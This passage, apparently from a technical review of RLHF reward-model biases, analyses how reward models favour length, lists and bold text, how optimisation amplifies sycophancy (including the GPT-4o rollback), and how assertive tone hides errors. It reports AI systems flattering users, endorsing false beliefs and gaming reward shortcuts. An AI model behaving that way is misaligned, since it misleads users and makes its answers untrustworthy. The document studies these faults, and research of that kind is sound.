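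Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five reward models. The ordinary reward models of Singhal and colleagues had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and answers. *PIKA* (2025) reports a moderate effect across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The answers its reward model chose were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

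### How much comes from omitted context

The evidence is stronger for a shortcut than for omitted context. Random pairing weakened the correlation with length without reducing accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues' retrained score fitted the choices almost as well as the original. Raters may also like length for its own sake, but the 55.7% on WebGPT could also reflect a preference for better content.

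Omitted context could make long answers win even if nobody values length, as in the aspirin example. None of these experiments varied the user's purpose while holding the prompt fixed, so we can't tell from them how much of the bias omitted context causes. It is probably not the main reason that reward models favoured length, because developers seem to have reversed that bias in several newer models by curating the data. But curation wouldn't help the reward model favour different answers for a student and a driver who ask the same question.

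An experiment to settle the matter would need three versions of each answer: a short one, one with padding and one with added relevant detail. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee already generate pairs that separate content from verbosity. The experimenters would randomly assign each rater a purpose, such as studying or listening while driving, and leave that purpose out of the prompt. Several raters would judge every pair under every purpose.

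The researchers would then fit reward models with and without the purpose as an input, and train a policy on each with the same β and reference policy. They would also fit one to ordinary comparisons, to see whether it favours padding that the raters don't. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Raters' choices | Reward model fitted to ordinary comparisons | Effect of adding the purpose |
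|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value length | They prefer padding for every purpose | Favours padding | None |
| The purpose decides | They want detail for some purposes and the short version for others | Favours the version that wins more often overall | Length changes to suit the purpose |
| The reward model takes a shortcut | They reject padding or don't care about it | Favours padding | Little or none |

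Adding the padded pairs to the reward model's training data should remove the bias if the model has learned to use length as a shortcut, but would strengthen it if raters value length. More than one explanation may hold, so the researchers should also test adding the purpose and the padded pairs separately and together. For purposes where raters want the short version, the drop in length after adding the purpose would measure how much of the excess length depends on omitted context. They would need to repeat the comparison at several values of β, because strong optimisation can keep answers long even after one of two causes has been removed.

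## Preference for lists, bold text and other formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because an editor can remove the bold type from an answer without changing a word. If a reward model scores the bold version higher than the plain one, the bold type must be the reason. Asking people to compare both versions then shows whether the reward model's scores match human preferences.

### Which judges favour which formats

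In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from seven open models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For each format, they took 200 answers that used it and made a copy of each without it. A judge unaffected by the format would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows how often five judges chose it, with ties counting as half.

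| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to compare answers | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| A general pairwise model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

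(The paper's separate breakdown of wins and ties gives 71% for GPT-4 on lists.)

The general pairwise model favours bold text and lists at least as consistently as FsfairX, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the formula causes the preference, though the two models may also differ in their training data.

The figures show the direction of each preference but not its strength. If raters chose the bold version 51% of the time in every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model would score it slightly higher in every pair, so the bold version would win 100% of the time. Some of the preference may be reasonable, since an answer written as a list can read awkwardly when the list formatting is removed. But formatting can outweigh differences in content. GPT-4 preferred a rigorous solution to a trigonometry problem over a plainer one with the same result,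 then reversed its choice when the researchers put parts of the plainer solution in bold.

Zhang and colleagues measured human preferences by counting formats in about 50,000 existing votes from Chatbot Arena, rather than by showing these pairs to people. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the chosen answers and 15.8% of the rejected ones. Users also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists. GPT-4 usually favoured these formats more strongly than users did, and it also favoured emojis and links, which users didn't. Because chosen and rejected answers also differ in content, these counts can't show that users wanted the formatting itself.

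### How a few hundred comparisons tilt a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer a format. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and deleted every sample that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

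| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chooses bold | Reward model chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs. So few pairs can affect the reward model because, after the deletions, no others contained the format. Every added pair favoured it, so the reward model learned that preference from its labels. Ordinary data would include some pairs in which the format was not preferred, but bold text is rare enough in preference datasets (Zhang and colleagues found it in under 2% of answers) that a small group of labels could still determine how the reward model scores it.

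Optimisation then made the formats more common. With a reward model that favoured both, best-of-N raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the policy already writes, but training changes what it writes, as the researchers showed with a version of Llama-3-8B that had rarely used bold. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to its own, after adjusting for length.

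| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Both versions of DPO used the same 60,000 prompts. In the three-round version, iterative DPO, the policy generated new answers to a third of the prompts in each round, and the reward model labelled them. Zhang and colleagues attribute iterative DPO's stronger bias to the policy's repeated chances to explore and exploit the reward model's preferences. The KL penalty probably contributed too, because each round used the latest policy as its reference. If one round multiplies the odds of a format by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its lead in reward, three rounds multiply them by exp(3Δ/β), which in the ideal case is the same as dividing β by three.

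This result can also occur without deliberate injection. Another team had trained the same starting model with iterative DPO, using an ordinary reward model, and 41.5% of the trained model's answers contained bold text.

The rising win rates are weak evidence that the answers improved, since GPT-4 favours bold text and lists. Over the three rounds, the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its score on the coding test HumanEval fell slightly. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) likewise reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

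### Where people and reward models disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed both people and reward models pairs of answers meant to differ in one feature. They tested structure (mainly lists), length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that other side effects of rewriting would tend to appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models use.

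The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the version with the feature. The last column gives the reward models' rate after the researchers corrected the training data.

| Feature | People | Reward models | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 79.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 44.9% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 21.7% |

The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

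A gap of this kind is direct evidence of a fault in the reward model. People judged the same pairs, so their taste can't explain why the model favours formatting more than they do. Nobody had trained a policy, so optimisation can't be the cause. The Bradley-Terry formula can match any probability for a single pair, so it doesn't force the gap. The remaining explanation is an error in estimation, probably from a shortcut like the one for length.

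The way reward models turn small majorities into consistent choices, as in the 51% example, can't easily explain these gaps. It would push a reward model's rate further from 50% than people's, in the same direction. But the reward models' rate was closer to 50% than people's on jargon, and on the opposite side of 50% on length.

A different objection is that the people in the test were not the ones who labelled the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, the original labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, so they may have minded jargon less than the new ones did. This objection is weaker for length and vagueness, which had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judgements.

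People liked structure as much as the reward models did, so the reward models' preference can be explained without an estimation error. The result covers one-sentence questions, and GPT-4o was instructed to make answers "more structured", which may have improved their organisation as well as adding lists. The prompt printed in the paper for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves unclear how GPT-4o produced the plain versions.

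To correct the data, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature barely changed the reward models' average score on RewardBench, a general test. The loss was still Bradley-Terry, so the old formula could represent the better scores. However, every added pair counts against the feature, whatever the prompt. That makes sense for vagueness, but people wanted structure, and the added pairs teach the reward model to reject it. After fine-tuning, reward models disagreed with people about structure 17.3% of the time, up from 12.6%, although with so few pairs this could be chance.

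Correcting a bias toward one feature can also strengthen the preference for another. FsfairX chose lists 68.5% of the time, while OffsetBias, a version retrained to correct biases other than formatting, chose them 84% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on such corrections and found that none had the evidence needed to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature.

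### When the right format depends on context

A numbered list suits instructions for changing a tyre but not a condolence message. As with length, a reward model that reads the prompt can learn this difference, so if it favours lists in condolence messages and raters don't, it has made an estimation error. Its training data may have contained few such messages, and a more flexible preference model wouldn't make up for the lack of data.

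Neither set of experiments tested this directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model record whether each training prompt asked for a list, but they report the labellers' choices for all prompts together.

The prompt usually doesn't indicate how the reader's screen will display the answer. Chatbots mark bold text and lists with Markdown, which some programs turn into formatting and others display as asterisks and other symbols. If most raters see bold type and like it, a reward model without information about the display will score answers with bold higher, even for readers who see asterisks.

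Giving a reward model information about how answers are displayed can't help if every rater saw formatted text. The developers would first have to collect ratings of answers shown as plain text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rating system with this limitation. The system's chat interface turns Markdown into formatted text, and its users preferred more heavily formatted answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text and tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. These votes are good evidence of what people want in that interface, but not of what they want in a plain-text email.

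### Rankings that adjust for style

Public rating sites face the same problem as reward models, since they fit Bradley-Terry scores to people's votes. The difference is that each score belongs to a chatbot instead of an answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for Chatbot Arena that adds style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, and z contains the differences between their answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold elements. Each difference is a proportion of the two answers' total, rescaled to make the features comparable. The weights γ measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and the strengths reflect the part of each chatbot's success that style doesn't explain. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emojis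 and tone added.

| | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 | – |
| 2024, length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 | – |
| 2025, with emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.004 |

The weight on lists fell by almost three-quarters once the formula included length, so most of the apparent advantage of lists was due to length. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a one-standard-deviation advantage in lists raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to only 50.8%, compared with 56.2% for length.

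This is far from the 89.5% preference for structure in the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. The regression could also miss a preference that depends on the prompt, since the effects of lists would average out if they help some answers and hurt others.

The weight for emojis is close to zero, while GPT-4 chose the version with emojis 87% of the time and FsfairX chose it 15% of the time. Their choices differ too much for both judges to be reproducing what users want.

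Length and formatting together still affected the rankings. The 2024 adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But style wasn't the only difference between these models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared answers from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It pointed out GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests.

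LMSYS warns that such a regression can't separate style from content that tends to accompany it. In Scale AI's regression, for example, slower answers also did better, although users probably didn't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

The method can also adjust for context outside the two answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found in May 2026 that voters in a new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer could also add a term for the reader's screen, if someone had recorded it.

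### How the blame divides

People seem to prefer lists, at least for short questions on a screen that displays lists properly. This preference becomes a fault when a policy uses lists where readers don't want them. That could happen because the reward model estimates preferences poorly, because the data don't record how the text was displayed, or because optimisation turns a moderate preference into a habit. Poor estimation plays a larger part in faults involving jargon, vagueness and emojis, where reward models depart from people's choices. For bold text, it is less certain how much comes from people and how much from estimation, because none of these studies gave people pairs that differed only in bold.

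Little of this suggests that the Bradley-Terry formula causes the preference for formatting. The preference model could still be wrong in the broader sense that it omits context, most plausibly whether the reader's screen renders the formatting. The experiment proposed for length could measure how much this omission contributes, if some raters saw the pairs as formatted text and others saw the raw symbols.

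## Sycophancy

A sycophantic model endorses a user's false belief, whether the user states it outright or builds it into a question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measures sycophancy as the share of a model's answers that endorse the user's view, averaged over prompts in which that view is false. The measure excludes agreement with a correct user, which is helpful, and mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user.

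The user's belief is in the prompt, so the reward model receives it. If the reward still favours agreement, raters may have preferred answers that agreed with the user. The reward model may also have learned to associate agreement with quality, because most claims users make are true, and then rewarded agreement with false claims too. Sycophancy may also come from the language model having learned to defer to users before preference training began.

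*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first systematic attempt to link sycophancy to preference data. It began by documenting the problem in five assistants. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so these results alone couldn't show whether that training caused the sycophancy.

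### What the choices reward

The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

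Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, but strong optimisation can magnify an advantage of that size, as it can with length on WebGPT.

The regression doesn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries.

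| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is right, so these data only weakly support the idea that raters simply enjoy flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. The comparison doesn't control for other qualities of the answers, whereas the regression tried to.

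Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most claims in its data are valid and agreeing with them is warranted. This would be an estimation error, like the length shortcut, and adding pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer corrects them should reduce it. The researchers didn't train reward models on these human labels, so they couldn't measure how often this happens.

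### How Claude 2's reward model behaved

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected ones became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began, but during that stage it repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' arguments depended more on whether the users liked them.

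The researchers then added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring it with the same reward model. Best-of-N sampling with these scores gave less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary scores. The reward model could therefore favour truth more strongly when the conversation included a request for it. Without that request, the conversation did not specify whether the user wanted accuracy or support, so missing context may explain part of the sycophancy.

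In a further test, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of 266 common misconceptions. That figure probably overstates how much agreement raises the score, because the sycophantic answers were more detailed and each was the best of 4,096 drafts. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

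Sharma and colleagues tested how much a better reward would help by instructing a model to be sycophantic and selecting the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and 25% with an ideal one that always scored truthful answers higher. The policy and the number of samples were the same, so the reward accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from the preference labels and how much from fitting the reward model to them.

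### From reward to behaviour

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why optimisation can either increase or decrease sycophancy. In the paper, β is the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL weight. The formulas below keep β as the KL weight, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of A · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves

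change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is also taken over the reference policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the rest, which the paper calls correcting answers. Call these two averages M_agree and M_correct. The result then takes a simpler form:

new odds of agreement = old odds · M_agree / M_correct

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correcting one. The trained policy agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the figures are 1.6% and 60%. A reference policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs therefore protects well against sycophancy when optimisation is weak, but much less when it is strong.

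When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and only the average rewards matter:

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) · Δ / β

Here p is the reference policy's rate of agreement and Δ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones.

Strong optimisation depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, so it can reduce agreement even when weak optimisation increases it. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 5% of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers then score higher on average. A policy that starts at 50% agreement rises to 58% at β = 1, but with stronger optimisation (lower β) it falls to 26% at β = 0.5 and almost to zero at β = 0.1.

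Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U is the share of reference answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)). As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the top answers, so the result depends on which kind of answer is most common among those top answers.

### A perfect fit can still reward agreement

The next step traces the reward gap back to raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which the paper calls mixed pairs, show directly which kind raters prefer. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

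B = average over mixed pairs of ln [ P(agreeing wins) / P(correcting wins) ]

Theorem 4 in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers the case where the preference model is correct. If raters choose exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores. Averaging over mixed pairs then gives Δ = B. A reward model with the right formula, unlimited data and no fitting error will therefore favour agreement whenever B is positive.

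The raters who pick the longer answer 70% of the time are a similar case. A general pairwise model would predict the same choices, so by the substitution test, the preference model is not the cause.

The average win rate can't replace B in the theorem, because B averages log-odds, which give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery and wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09, so their average reward is lower than that of corrections.

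This example also shows a limit on what the mean gap can predict. If the reference policy agrees half the time, training reduces agreement only when β is above about 10. At β = 1, the policy stops writing crude flattery, writes more tactful flattery and agrees 57% of the time, even though an auditor who checked only average rewards would have judged the reward model safe.

### What a wrong preference model could change

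Raters' choices may not fit Bradley-Terry, and then Δ can differ from B. Theorem 5 limits the difference. Let ε be the average gap between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The last term comes from the slope of the log-odds, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at probability p, so it is at most 1/(δ(1 − δ)) in this range. If the probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is 0.05, the term is 0.05/0.16, or 0.31. Any B above 0.31 then guarantees a reward that favours agreement. If the win rate is the same in every mixed pair, this threshold corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. The guarantee is much weaker when some choices are nearly unanimous. With probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and the same average error, the threshold rises to 1.05, or a win rate of about 74%.

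The same reasoning gives an upper limit, so in the first case a fitting error could add at most 0.31 to the gap. The proof doesn't assume that the scores are the best possible fit, so the limit also applies to a real reward model with estimation errors, provided someone can measure ε.

Misspecification can give the fitted gap the opposite sign from B. The paper's example is the four-answer cycle in which b beats d 98% of the time. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. B is +0.32, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of −0.07. Theorem 5 gives no guarantee here because the average fitting error is 0.17 and one probability is 0.98.

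In this example, though, the wrong preference model makes the reward less sycophantic. The agreeing answers win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, and B is positive mainly because b beats d by a wide margin. The fitted scores also predict 48%, because at the best fit each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as in the proof of the Borda theorem. The totals for all the agreeing answers are therefore equal too. Comparisons between two agreeing answers add the same amount to both totals, so the predicted and actual wins over correcting answers must also be equal.

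With unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, a Bradley-Terry model can't overstate how often agreeing answers win overall. It can still get the margins of particular answers wrong, and those errors can change the average gap or rank the wrong answer first. Nobody has measured B and ε on real raters' choices about false beliefs, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

### How often rewards favour agreement

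The paper's experiments measured the reward gap directly. The prompts were trivia and common-misconception questions with added pressure from the user, either a tentative suggestion or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

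The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters usually prefer an explained correction.

Several features of the design make the exact share uncertain. The instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for this. Agreement isn't an error for some of the listed prompts, including those in which the user suggests the correct answer and one that asks for the model's favourite colour. The researchers also had no human choices for these pairs, so a positive gap could come from the raters or from a poor fit.

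They then tested whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, separately for prompts with positive and negative gaps. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second. This supports the account of optimisation, though the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so some match between the gaps and the results was likely. A related checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

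An agreement penalty added to the reward could block the increase, although such penalties can have side effects.

### Deference before preference training

If a model defers to users before anyone has fitted a reward, the preference model can't be the origin of that deference. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for deference in 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text. Others had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some of these had then gone through DPO.

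The researchers used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option from the model, so they could measure how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the log-odds, separately from how strongly the model had favored its own answer. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so a released model may change its answer less often than its base model without giving the user's claim less weight.

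Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Part of this deference was priming, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about which option is correct, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Later training often widened the differences in how much the models deferred to each source, but rarely changed how the sources ranked.

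The tendency to give way in conversation, by contrast, arose mostly after the base model was trained. When researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version that the researchers could compare with its base gave up correct answers more often, even at the same level of certainty. When the user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, these later versions adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question.

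This habit of giving way had appeared by the supervised fine-tuning stage, which uses no comparisons and no Bradley-Terry formula. In Tülu-3, the fine-tuned version gave way most, and DPO reduced the habit. In OLMo-2, the DPO version gave way more often than the fine-tuned one. Preference training can therefore weaken or strengthen the habit, as the covariance formula predicts, but Yao and colleagues didn't measure the reward gaps that would confirm this explanation.

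Other studies disagree about when the behaviour develops. Yao and colleagues report that one group found that base models with 3–4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time, while another found that the behaviour grew mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' main results come from models with 7–8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

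The effects of the early and late causes can multiply. In the formula for the new odds, the old odds come from pretraining and fine-tuning, and the reward multiplies them by M_agree / M_correct. Better labels would change this factor but not the old odds.

### Sycophancy without human raters

Training can also increase sycophancy when no human compares answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a language-model judge. The judge scored the answers directly, so the experiment involved no Bradley-Terry model. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, the researchers used one set of instructions for the judge to prioritise the value and another to prioritise its opposite.

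After 1,000 training steps, models trained to prioritise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0, and for supportiveness it reached 6.0. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

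Only the judge's instructions differed within each pair, so the instructions caused the gap. This shows that biased labelling can produce sycophancy without a wrong preference model. The experiment can't show how common such bias is, because the researchers picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 random values moved the rate in both directions.

Information about the user can make a trained model more sycophantic. In tests on 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Telling the policy more about each user to fix the problem of hidden context may therefore also help it flatter them.

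### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites this explanation as consistent with its own account. OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

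If that diagnosis is right, the fault came mainly from what the new signal measured and how heavily OpenAI weighted it. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the signal need not involve a Bradley-Terry comparison, and a more flexible preference model would have learned the same approval. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so asking for their overall impression didn't expose the problem.

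The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a version that differed only in the thumbs-up reward.

### When people judge answers to their own questions

Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who asked the question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this arrangement, which it calls author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic rewards than labelling by independent raters. The paper suggests that raters may favour an agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. The second reason should matter most when raters wrote the prompt, since they then share whatever belief it expresses.

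The effect could be large. Suppose again that raters who share the false belief choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If people label the prompts they wrote, the agreeing answer leads by 2.20 points. If independent raters label them and a fifth share the belief, they choose the agreeing answer only 34% of the time, and it trails by 0.66 points. But if more than 43% of the independent raters share the belief, they still choose the agreeing answer more often than not. Independent labelling would therefore help more with unusual errors than with popular misconceptions.

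Existing data don't show whether writing the question affects a rater's preference for agreement. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, and they showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers played the user, and their preference for agreement was weaker on those claims but slightly stronger overall. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't attribute the contrast to authorship.

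The preference for agreeable answers did not consistently weaken when people had more at stake. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The figures include valid claims, so the rise in Chatbot Arena may not mean that users wanted more flattery.

A direct test would use questions in which people express false beliefs. The askers would compare answers that agree with the belief against answers that correct it. Independent raters, having already stated their own view of the claim, would judge the same pairs. If raters who share the belief favour agreement as much as the askers do, the shared belief explains the preference. If the askers favour it more, writing the question has an effect of its own. Any preference for agreement among raters who reject the belief would suggest kindness towards the user.

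## Overconfident and assertive answers

A model can state doubtful claims too firmly, either through an assertive tone, which presents a claim as settled, or through its stated confidence, a number such as 80% that it gives when asked how sure it is. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An assertive tone is fine in a model that is nearly always right, since its answers rarely need hedging.

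Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has an error of 30 points. If it assigned 70% to every answer instead, its error would be zero, although those confidence scores wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

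### Assertive wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many factual errors people notice. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain to some prompts, and an instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive to others. Crowd workers who couldn't see the instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

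| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have checked.

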